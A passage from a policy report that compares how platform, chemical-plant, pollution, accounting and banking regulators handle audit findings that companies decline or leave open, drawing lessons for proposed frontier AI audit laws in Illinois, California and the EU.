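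BDO also described 14 other provisions as "positive with comments" without testing how X applied them, because it had seen no occasion for X to apply them. One of these is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It seems surprising that a platform as large as X had no such users in ten months. In the previous audit, FTI had recommended a documented procedure for these suspensions, and X had promised one by the third quarter of 2025. BDO's audit period ended on 30 June, before the procedure was due.

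Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and the DSA lets them change auditors. There can be good reasons to do so, and some other EU laws require companies to rotate auditors to keep the relationship from becoming too close. X's motive is unknown. But of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second, and FTI was the only auditor to have given a negative opinion on systemic risks.

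### Google's answers in 2025

Google's experience is more encouraging. Its 2025 report answers 19 distinct recommendations from EY about Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. Google accepted or had already carried out 14 of them and said it would assess or consider the other 5. It refused none outright. The comparison with X is approximate, because many of X's items combine several recommendations:

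| | X, 2024 (FTI) | X, 2025 (BDO) | Google, 2025 (EY) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items or recommendations to answer | 37 | 0 | 19 |
| Accepted or already carried out | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Partly accepted | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided or unclear | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Annual audits can also show whether a platform has kept its promises. Google says that 11 of the 21 negative opinions it received in 2025 concerned problems it had fully fixed during the audit, and that 9 of those 11 related to the first audit. EY had assessed the fixes, so the evidence does not come only from Google.

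EY's requests to Google were fairly easy to meet. In one test, EY checked 30 messages to people whose reports of illegal content had been unsuccessful. Two of the messages, or 6.7 percent, did not explain how to challenge the decision. EY treated an error rate above 5 percent as material, so it gave a negative opinion, and Google updated its guidelines and quality checks. On systemic risks, EY recommended better records of how Google scores each risk, clearer templates and more detailed tracking of mitigations. It did not recommend changing YouTube's recommendation system or reducing any particular risk.

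The five undecided answers show how an explanation can become routine. EY said YouTube "should consider" making a reporting menu work for people without a YouTube channel. Google replied that it was considering the recommendation and that these users could already use a web form. This technically satisfied the recommendation, since EY had asked Google only to consider the change. Readers would have to wait for the next round to learn whether the menu changed.

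### Benchmarks written by the platforms

EY could find fault with the messages because it could count errors and compare them with a maximum error rate. Articles 34 and 35 have no such agreed benchmark. After reviewing all 19 first-round reports, Albert concluded that auditors had mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a mitigation. X was the only platform to receive a negative opinion on either article. Four others, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, received no opinion on the main duties because of Commission investigations.

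Where auditors did make recommendations on systemic risks, Albert found them generally vague and procedural. Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, each recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. None said that the platform should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

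Platforms filled many of the gaps themselves. In Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025), management takes responsibility for legal interpretations and developing benchmarks. EY's contract with Meta for the Facebook audit excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year. An auditor who accepts that definition is checking Facebook against its own rule, much as an Illinois auditor will check a developer against its own framework.

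Auditors can reasonably object that if they wrote their own standards, a platform's result might depend on which firm it hired. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on a much narrower duty, letting influencers label paid posts. It finds that auditors interpreted even this duty inconsistently, although they judged every platform compliant. Holznagel accepts that more interpretation would make audits more subjective, but considers the disagreement useful, as it is when lower courts reach different conclusions about a new law. FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors can at least be open about their standards. FTI used specific readability tests to decide whether X's terms were written in clear language, and disclosed the benchmark.

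The lack of benchmarks also makes the overall trend hard to interpret. KPMG (2026) reports that negative opinions fell from 11 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the second, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. Google's fixes suggest that some of this improvement is real. The negative opinions about X disappeared too, but on systemic risks this was because its new auditor gave no opinion.

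### The fine on X

The Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA on 5 December 2025, fining X 120 million euros. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate advertising archive, and a failure to give researchers proper access to public data.

The audit is unlikely to have played a large part in the fine. The Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2024 (EU Law Analysis, 2025), before FTI completed its report in late August. Albert writes that the fine rests on the Commission's own legal findings, though audits can add to the factual background. The European Commission describes audits as "one among several sources" of information for supervision.

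FTI was more lenient about the archive than the Commission was. It gave "positive with comments" opinions on two of the provisions about the archive and recommended improvements to searching and record-keeping. X declined both recommendations, saying it would wait for the Commission's decision. The Commission then found that the archive broke the law. Accepting FTI's advice might not have prevented the fine, since the Commission had wider objections.

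EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) reports that X had 90 days to comply or face further penalties. For the advertising archive and researcher access, the first step under Article 75 is an action plan that includes an audit of whether X carries it out. Chan's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* reports that the Commission closed a similar case over TikTok's advertising archive on the day it fined X, after TikTok promised changes. Once the Commission makes such a promise binding, it can fine a platform for breaking it without proving the original breach.

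The decision did not cover Articles 34 and 35, the subject of X's most important refusals. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national authorities studied the first round of risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. But more than a year after X declined FTI's advice on Articles 34 and 35, the Commission had not ruled on whether X's existing measures were enough.

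## Industrial plants: duties to answer safety findings, and a pollution audit experiment

A platform under the EU's Digital Services Act can decline its auditor's advice for almost any reason, as long as it writes the reason down. US chemical safety law is stricter. A plant breaks the law if it fails to answer an audit finding or to correct a real deficiency. Even so, some plants have left findings open for years, including a refinery where an explosion killed 15 people. An experiment with pollution auditors in India tested whether audit findings are true in the first place.

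### The duty to answer each finding

Two federal agencies regulate dangerous chemical processes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people and the environment outside the plant. OSHA issued its process safety standard in 1992, and EPA issued its Risk Management Program in 1996. For the most heavily regulated processes, EPA's accident prevention rules are "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

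Both OSHA's and EPA's rules require a plant to audit its own compliance at least every three years. *Compliance Audits* (2004), part of a Department of Energy handbook, reproduces OSHA's version. The audit must verify that the plant's safety procedures "are adequate and are being followed". The company must then "promptly determine and document an appropriate response" to each finding, and document that it has corrected the deficiencies. J. J. Keller's *Compliance audits* (2024) gives almost the same wording for EPA's rule.

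Suppose an auditor finds that a refinery has not tested a gas alarm for two years. If the manager files the report and does nothing, the refinery has broken the rule, and OSHA does not have to show that the alarm would have failed. If the manager writes "we will test it in March" and nobody does, the refinery has also broken the rule, because it answered the finding but did not correct it.

The rule demands less of the auditor, who need only be "knowledgeable in the process" and can be a plant employee. It also does not define "promptly" as a number of days.

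### Four grounds for declining a recommendation

Plants also receive recommendations from a process hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. A team with engineering and operating expertise must update the analysis at least every five years. The company must resolve the team's recommendations in a timely manner, but OSHA allows it to resolve some by declining them.

Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations* (2018), by a process safety consultancy, lists the four grounds OSHA accepts. The company must document in writing, with adequate evidence, that at least one of them applies. The examples here imagine a team that recommends a second high-level alarm for a storage tank:

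| Ground for declining | Example |
|---|---|
| The team's analysis contains material factual errors | The tank already has a second alarm, which the team missed |
| The measure is not necessary to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors | The tank holds only water, and an overflow could not hurt anyone |
| An alternative would protect people sufficiently | An automatic valve would stop the flow before the tank overfilled |
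| The measure is infeasible | No available alarm works at the tank's temperature |

Cost is not on the list, although a company might argue that a very expensive measure is infeasible. The second ground covers only workers, which makes sense for OSHA but would be a strange test for a risk to the plant's neighbours.

These grounds come from OSHA's guidance on hazard analyses, and the rule on compliance audits has no similar list. A company could presumably answer a mistaken audit finding by documenting the mistake, but if the plant has broken the safety standard, it has to correct the deficiency. Plants therefore have more freedom to refuse advice on making a process safer (roughly Finding B) than to refuse to follow the rules (roughly Finding A).

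OSHA can also question a company's reasons. In its original enforcement directive, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), the agency told inspectors to compare the quality of a plant's procedures with acceptable industry practice. That directive is now archived. A revision (OSHA, 2015) made minor wording changes but did not alter enforcement policy.

### Old findings at a Texas refinery

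Delek Refining bought a refinery in Tyler, Texas, whose previous owner had left safety findings unresolved. OSHA inspected the refinery and cited Delek for not resolving them. According to OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations, OSHA alleged that some of the unresolved hazard analysis recommendations dated from 1994, about 14 years before the case began.

In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Delek Refining, Ltd*, the commission upheld citations against Delek for leaving 16 hazard analysis items and 10 audit findings unaddressed. Delek argued that the previous owner was responsible for answering them. The commission replied that a new owner takes on this duty along with the process, since the danger remains after a refinery is sold. Delek also argued that OSHA had missed its deadline to issue a citation within six months of a violation. The commission disagreed, holding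 that the violation continued every day the company left the problems unaddressed.

A federal appeals court disagreed on timing in 2016 and threw out both citations. Its reasoning gives companies an incentive to ignore findings in the states it covers, which include Texas and Louisiana, where much of the country's oil is refined. If OSHA takes too long to notice, it may lose the chance to penalise the company, at least until another audit repeats the finding. A legislature could avoid this by making each day without an answer a separate violation.

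The commission had set a total penalty of only $21,150 for four violations, including these two. A company that expected to pay about $5,000 for ignoring ten audit findings would have little financial reason to make an expensive fix.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack open to the air, instead of going to a flare that could have burned it safely. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

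The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, found in its 2007 final report that surveys, studies and audits had identified deep-seated safety problems at the refinery in the years before the explosion. It described the typical response of BP's managers as "too little, too late". A separate panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that auditors at BP's US refineries had repeatedly reported some of the same problems, which suggests that the company had not fixed the causes.

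One specific warning came in 1992, when OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, over a similar drum and stack that released flammable material into the air. OSHA dropped the citation in a settlement, and the refinery kept using equipment of this kind. Faulty instruments, tired operators and badly placed work trailers also contributed to the explosion, so the investigators did not blame it on one ignored recommendation. But they found that BP had known about many of the wider problems.

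By then, the duty to answer audit findings had applied to the refinery for nearly 13 years. Part of the explanation is that OSHA rarely checked. In its 1992 directive, it had warned that comprehensive inspections would take a lot of staff and that it could do only a limited number each year. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had completed nine such inspections in its targeted industries between 1995 and the explosion, none at a refinery.

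BP paid a penalty of about $21 million in 2005 and agreed to correct the hazards. Four years later OSHA alleged 270 failures to do what BP had promised, and in 2010 BP agreed to pay another $50.6 million over them. OSHA could seek much larger sums than in the Delek case because BP had already agreed to fix the hazards and OSHA counted each uncorrected one separately.

### EPA's third-party audits

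EPA has cited poor compliance audits as a factor that made some past chemical accidents more severe. This was one of its reasons for requiring certain plants to use outside auditors. The current text, in eCFR's *Third-party audits*, has the most detailed duty to respond of any regime described so far:

1. Within 90 days of receiving the final report, the plant must determine an appropriate response to each finding and set a schedule for addressing the deficiencies.
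2. A senior corporate officer must certify the response, acknowledging that a knowingly false statement can lead to fines and imprisonment.
3. The plant must carry out the schedule, and record what it did about each deficiency and when it finished.
4. The audit committee of the company's board, if there is one, must immediately receive the response and the record of corrections.

The officer certifies that the company has corrected the deficiencies or is correcting them, so the company could not respond to a real deficiency just by disagreeing. The personal certification also makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them about the problem.

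The auditor must have experience with the type of plant and cannot accept a job with its owner for two years after submitting the report. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. It keeps the audit report and its response on site and does not have to send them to EPA routinely, so an official may learn of an overdue correction only by inspecting the plant or asking for the records.

Outside auditors have not yet begun work under this rule, and may never do so. EPA has changed its position repeatedly:

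| Year | EPA's decision or proposal |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Require a third-party audit after one reportable accident |
| 2019 | Withdraw the requirement before it applied to any plant |
| 2024 | Restore it, with plants having to comply from May 2027 |
| 2026 | Propose either to withdraw it again or to limit it to plants with two accidents in five years |

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) introduced the audits. EPA withdrew them in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) because it preferred to improve compliance at the minority of plants that performed badly, without adding requirements for the rest. The second option in the 2026 proposal would delay the start of the audits until three years after the final rule and end them ten years later, unless EPA decided to continue them. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management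 Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that EPA had received about 31,000 comments and that a final rule was likely in late 2026. Until then, the existing rules apply.

EPA's main argument in 2026 is that it has little data on whether outside audits improve compliance. It adds that a poor auditor's useless or harmful recommendations could distract a plant from real dangers. Both points are fair, and the second would apply to any law that made an auditor's advice binding.

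Its argument that one accident is a poor reason to require an audit is weaker. EPA counted 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013 and found that 65 percent did not have another within ten years, which means 35 percent did. Between 2014 and 2023, 757 plants had at least one accident, or about 6 percent of the roughly 12,000 in the program. The comparison ignores differences in plant size and type, but a plant that has had one accident seems much more likely than average to have another.

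Either option would keep the ordinary three-year audit and the duty to answer its findings. EPA also still supports the 90-day deadline for plants that would continue to need an outside auditor. The dispute is mostly about who should do the audit.

EPA does propose to cut back a separate comply-or-explain requirement. The 2024 rule requires plants to report certain safety recommendations they have declined, with their reasons, and to give them to people nearby who ask. The recommendations concern natural hazards, the location of buildings, backup power for monitoring equipment and gaps between old and current engineering standards. EPA estimates that dropping the reports would save about $130,000 a year nationwide, out of total savings of more than $230 million. Written reasons evidently cost little to produce, at least when a plant has already done the analysis. Primatech notes that EPA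 had earlier proposed similar reporting for declined third-party audit findings, but the cost estimates for the 2024 rule do not include this, so EPA seems to have dropped the idea.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides some of the data that regulators usually lack. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where many industrial plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, much as a frontier developer will in Illinois.

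The economists studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half for a new system and left the rest in the usual one:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Did anyone check the readings? | Not routinely | Yes. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of them |
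| Did accuracy affect the auditor's pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants in the usual audit system to measure the same smokestacks the auditors had tested. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors falsified some of them.

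Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so incompetence alone does not explain the false readings. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

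The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. California's tentative idea of having the state assign AI auditors would copy only one of those changes. If the developer still paid the assigned auditor and nobody checked the auditor's work, the auditor might be less honest than those in Gujarat.

### More inspections, but few extra penalties

The same four economists tested in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) whether the regulator could have achieved the same result by sending more of its own inspectors. They roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants in Gujarat.

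Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator imposed few additional severe penalties, and average pollution barely changed. The regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but it generally did so only for extreme polluters. Most of the additional violations were too small to warrant these penalties.

The economists' main explanation is poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited about half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The economists estimated that inspections the regulator chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This supports giving regulators discretion, and also suggests that an extra finding has little effect when everyone knows the regulator will not act on it.

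The audit experiment fits this explanation. A very dirty plant could no longer rely on a friendly auditor to hide its emissions from an agency that sometimes closed such plants, even though the regulator had gained no new powers. Honest findings were useful because the regulator was already willing to punish the worst violations. Neither study tested this directly, because neither changed the regulator's willingness to impose penalties. Expecting better auditors to have the same effect in Illinois would still be risky, because the Attorney General there cannot penalise a developer for a weak biological-misuse filter alone.

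### A limit that anyone can measure

The audit experiment is relevant to frontier AI mainly because AI evaluators also depend on the companies they assess, for access and sometimes for money. But Gujarat's auditors had a much easier question to answer, because the law set a maximum concentration of particulates and a second engineer could measure the same smokestack to check whether the first had reported a false reading.

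Repeat checks would work well for Finding A, because a second auditor could confirm that there was no record of the skipped filter test. For Finding B, a second auditor could repeat the test and catch a first auditor who had falsely reported 99 instead of 90, but could not settle whether 90 is enough.

Pressure from a developer may also affect an AI audit in ways that a repeat check would miss. An auditor that wants to keep a client can report the right number and still call the filter "reasonable", and a second auditor's different opinion would not prove that the first was dishonest. Random assignment would also help less, because there are few large developers and qualified auditors, so an auditor that had displeased one developer might soon need access from it again.

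Chemical safety is closer to Finding B, because no law specifies how many alarms every tank must have. Companies and inspectors argue about whether a safeguard is sufficient, but they can consult published engineering codes and decades of accident records. An AI regulator judging a developer's reasons for keeping its filter would have much less to consult.

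## Finance: deadlines for fixing audit findings, and findings left open

The regulator of US accounting firms gives them 12 months to fix audit findings, while OSHA requires chemical plants to respond "promptly" and has never said how many days that means. Financial regulators also tend to have stronger powers than regulators in the other audit systems, including the power to order a specific fix. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed in March 2023.

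### Twelve months to avoid publication

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors check individual audits and each firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises staff. They put criticisms of quality controls in a part of the inspection report that is private at first. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, those criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board makes them public (PCAOB, *Remediation*).

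The firm does not have to finish every correction in that time. PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* calls for "substantial, good faith progress" towards quality control goals. A firm that disagrees with the board's decision can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to review it. According to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the board publishes the criticisms if the firm does not request a review or the SEC does not object.

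Publication can take much longer than 12 months. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had issued in May 2008. Deloitte's 12 months to fix the problems had ended in May 2009, so investors waited another 29 months to read the criticisms.

A frontier developer in Illinois must publish its audit findings whether or not it fixes the problems, so it has less reason to fix them. If Illinois had the PCAOB's rule, the developer that received Finding B, the weak biological-misuse filter, could keep the finding private by strengthening the filter, but it could not decide for itself that a token improvement was enough.

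The drawback is that customers would use the model for at least a year without knowing about the weakness, and the developer might replace the model before anyone found out. The threat to publish is also less credible for a biological filter, because details of how it fails could help an attacker. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing only the conclusion.

It is unclear how much accounting firms fear having criticisms published. Some criticisms evidently persist, because the PCAOB (2024) issued extra guidance that covers why firms struggle to fix them. Large companies have few big accounting firms to choose from, so a criticised firm may not lose many clients. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that members of Congress proposed in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB, so legislators considering a comparable body for AI auditors should expect political opposition.

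### Companies that disclosed the same weakness for years

Companies listed in the United States must maintain internal controls over their financial reporting, such as requiring a second person to approve any large payment. A company that finds a "material weakness", a gap in these controls that could let a significant error into its accounts, must disclose it.

On 29 January 2019 the SEC announced settlements with four companies whose internal control failures had lasted for seven to 10 consecutive annual reporting periods (SEC, 2019). The companies had disclosed the material weaknesses in their annual reports each year, and the SEC did not accuse any of them of making false statements (Cleary Gottlieb, *SEC Announces Enforcement Cases on Public Company Internal Controls*, 2019).

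The SEC could still act because section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies to maintain adequate controls regardless of what they disclose (Locke Lord, 2019). Locke Lord adds that the companies were slow to fix the weaknesses even after SEC staff contacted them, and that one had still not finished when it settled.

The Illinois frontier AI law has no equivalent of that second duty. If it also required effective safeguards, publishing Finding B would not protect the developer and might be used as evidence against it.

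However, the SEC had an easier case than an AI regulator would, because the four companies had admitted in their own reports that their controls were inadequate. The developer that declines Finding B says that stopping 90 of 100 dangerous requests is enough, so a regulator would first have to show that it isn't.

The penalties were also small, ranging from $35,000 to $200,000 according to WilmerHale's *Recent Enforcement Actions Underscore Importance Of Timely Remediating Material Weaknesses In ICFR* (2019). The hypothetical developer, with its turnover of $20 billion, takes in $200,000 about every five minutes. (The four companies were much smaller.)

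The SEC usually acts on weak internal controls after a company's accounts have turned out to be wrong. Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Targets Ineffective Controls* counted 930 SEC enforcement releases between 1999 and January 2019 that cited problems with internal controls. In 723 of them, the company had also restated its accounts, meaning it had corrected figures it had already published. A company with a known weakness but accurate accounts could reasonably expect the SEC to leave it alone for several years.

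### Skilled person reviews in the United Kingdom

British financial regulators can choose the auditor and then make its recommendations binding. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a bank or other financial firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator can approve the financial firm's choice or appoint someone itself, and the financial firm pays in both cases. Regulators normally commission these reviews when they are already worried about something, rather than every year.

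The skilled person's recommendations have no legal force of their own. But section 55L lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) impose requirements on a firm without proving that the firm has broken a rule, as long as they would advance one of the FCA's objectives, such as protecting consumers. The firm can challenge the decision before a tribunal. If the firm disobeys a requirement, the FCA can fine it, and the Act sets no maximum.

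An AI regulator with the same powers would have a powerful way to deal with Finding B. Suppose a skilled person reported that the developer's filter was too weak. The regulator could require the filter to stop 99 of 100 dangerous requests by 1 March. If it still stopped only 90 on that date, the developer would be in breach, with no need to argue again about whether 90 was enough. The regulator could rely on the skilled person's report, whereas the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the model itself first.

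The FCA's case against the online bank Monzo shows how the regulator enforces a requirement. In 2020, concerned about Monzo's checks against financial crime, the FCA required an independent review and barred the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo still opened accounts for more than 34,000 of them over the next two years. In July 2025, nearly five years after the ban, the FCA fined it £21.1 million for this and for its earlier weak checks. The FCA did not have to show that any of the 34,000 customers had committed a crime. The ban seems to have accompanied the review rather than come from its recommendations, but the FCA would enforce a requirement based on a recommendation in the same way.

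Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made little use of their ample powers, but the FCA has also lacked the power to punish misconduct that a report identified. In 2016 a skilled person reported that a unit of Royal Bank of Scotland had mistreated many struggling small businesses. Two years later the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank for this, because the unit's work was largely unregulated.

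### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of these securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

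The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its examiners, who are public officials, report two kinds of finding. A bank must fix a "matter requiring attention" over a reasonable period and a "matter requiring immediate attention" sooner. In a May 2022 letter, examiners told the bank that they could change a finding from the first kind to the second if the bank responded too slowly (Federal Reserve, 2023).

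Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, which Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* puts at about three times the average for a bank. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure lists 12 of the 31 as requiring immediate attention, and five of those 12 had been open for more than a year. The oldest finding dated from June 2019. Six findings from November 2021 concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, including its stress tests and emergency funding plan, and were still open when depositors ran on the bank 16 months later.

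Supervisors could have done much more than issue findings. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets federal regulators order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" and, in serious cases, fine it for every day the practice continues. Other powers were easier to use. The 2023 review, including the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, describes what supervisors did with them:

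| What supervisors could do | What they did |
|---|---|
| Lower the bank's ratings | They considered it in late 2021 and did it in August 2022 |
| Agree an informal, non-public plan with the bank for correcting its problems | They announced one in August 2022, and it was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later |
| Seek an enforcement action with temporary controls, such as a limit on risk-taking or an independent review | They did not recommend one after finding serious management failures in May 2022 |
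| Cite the bank for having no chief risk officer | They decided not to, because the bank was looking for one. The post was empty from April to December 2022 |

### Why supervisors did not escalate

Staff gave the Federal Reserve's reviewers several explanations. Supervisors had rated the bank "satisfactory" in May 2021, and a new team did not want to reverse that rating within a few months without more evidence. The bank was still making money, which made its poor risk management seem less urgent. Staff also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an informal agreement about its technology problems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it.

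The draft agreement of 2022 was delayed further because several offices at the Federal Reserve and California's regulator had to review it. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would produce more findings to include, which slowed action on the existing ones.

A review that the Federal Reserve commissioned from Starling Advisory Group reached a different conclusion about the cause. Its initial findings, released in September 2026, were that staff knew or should have known about the bank's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that Starling blamed the delay on unclear decision-making authority and a long-standing fear of acting without certainty. Starling rejected the idea that the lighter regulation introduced in 2018 or directives from the previous head of supervision had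 caused it.

Evidence supports both accounts. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that its inspector general examined 35 earlier bank failures in 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. That review came seven years before the 2018 changes, which supports Starling's account. But staff specifically linked dropping the agreement in 2021 to what policymakers wanted at the time. Staff who were already in the habit of caution could easily have become more cautious when they thought their superiors preferred it.

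Neither account suggests that supervisors lacked the legal power to act. The Federal Reserve's reviewers wrote that it could carry out their ideas for improvement under its existing authority. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness who criticised supervisors for drifting into management consulting also described their tools as "already-considerable". Earlier action could at least have made the bank limit its risks while it worked through the findings. It might not have saved the bank, since even a firm order in late 2022 would have left only a few months to repair the bank's finances.

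The Federal Reserve has since tried to make inaction harder. Examiners now send senior officials a monthly report of unresolved concerns. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with a leader accountable for all supervision there, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

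Similar changes could help the European Commission if it hesitated to use its power to request a stronger filter, but they would do little for the Illinois Attorney General, who still could not impose a penalty for Finding B.

### Higher thresholds for bank findings in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have also changed what examiners can treat as a finding. Bowman argues that examiners spent too much time on paperwork and too little on the risks that could make a bank fail. In an October 2026 speech, she said that none of the 54 findings issued to Silicon Valley Bank from 2019 onwards addressed its core financial risks (The Ritz Herald, *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). That seems overstated, because the open findings included six on liquidity and one on how the bank modelled interest rates. But those findings mostly concerned the bank's tests,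 models and plans, and did not require it to hold fewer risky securities or attract more stable deposits.

The Federal Reserve issued new principles for its examiners in late 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, set a separate test for each stage:

| Stage | The April 2026 test |
|---|---|
| Issuing a finding on safety grounds | The problem has caused significant harm to the bank's finances, or would create a "significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not fix it in time |
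| Taking enforcement action over an unsafe practice | The same test with "abnormal" in place of "significant", meaning substantially higher |
| Closing a finding | The bank has fully fixed the problem. Examiners normally rely on the bank's own internal auditors to confirm this and do not wait to see whether the fix lasts |

Examiners must also describe each problem clearly enough that an ordinary bank employee would know what a corrected version looks like. This rule would improve Finding B considerably, because the auditor would have to describe an adequate filter instead of just calling the present one too weak.

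Relying on internal auditors is riskier. It saves examiners from repeating work, and they do not have to rely on internal auditors who are ineffective. But in November 2021 the Federal Reserve criticised only the audit oversight of liquidity at Silicon Valley Bank, and it did not criticise the internal audit department's overall effectiveness until May 2022. Before then, examiners following the new rule might have closed findings on other subjects on the word of ineffective auditors.

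It is hard to say whether the new tests would have led to earlier action against Silicon Valley Bank. The memo's examples of significant harm include a loss that would leave a bank short of capital if it valued its assets at current prices. Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses exceeded its capital, so it would have met that test. But in August 2022 supervisors agreed that its management failures did not appear to threaten its safety, so they might not have been able to issue findings about those failures under the new standard.

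The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, put similar limits into a binding rule on 27 August 2026. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them and relies on guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound” Practices* (2026). Its vice chair can grant exceptions.

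Under the new rule, a practice that has not yet caused material harm is "unsafe or unsound" only if it is imprudent and likely to materially harm the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The OCC and FDIC declined to define "likely" as a percentage or to say how soon the harm must be expected. Their *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) gives clarity, consistency and a focus on serious financial risks as reasons for the rule, and cites the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as evidence that examiners needed that focus.

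Opponents told the OCC and FDIC that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that by the time harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. The two regulators replied that the first claim did not match their experience. Fortune's *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision* reports that Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when Silicon Valley Bank failed, made a criticism of the wider changes similar to the opponents'. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports, citing people familiar with the division, that some examiners have taken Bowman's policies as a signal not to be tough on banks. If so, the changes may be reinforcing the caution that Starling blamed for the delay.

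The OCC and FDIC rule also removes some of the regulators' discretion. An examiner who saw a possible but unlikely disaster could previously argue for an order, and the regulator could decide whether to issue one. Now the regulator cannot treat the practice as unsafe on that basis, though it can still act if the bank has broken a law. Under a similar rule for frontier AI, a regulator could still enforce Finding A, the skipped test, wherever the law required the test. The rule would probably prevent an order on Finding B, because a biological attack using the model could be catastrophic without being likely.

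## Arguments for and against a statutory duty to act on findings

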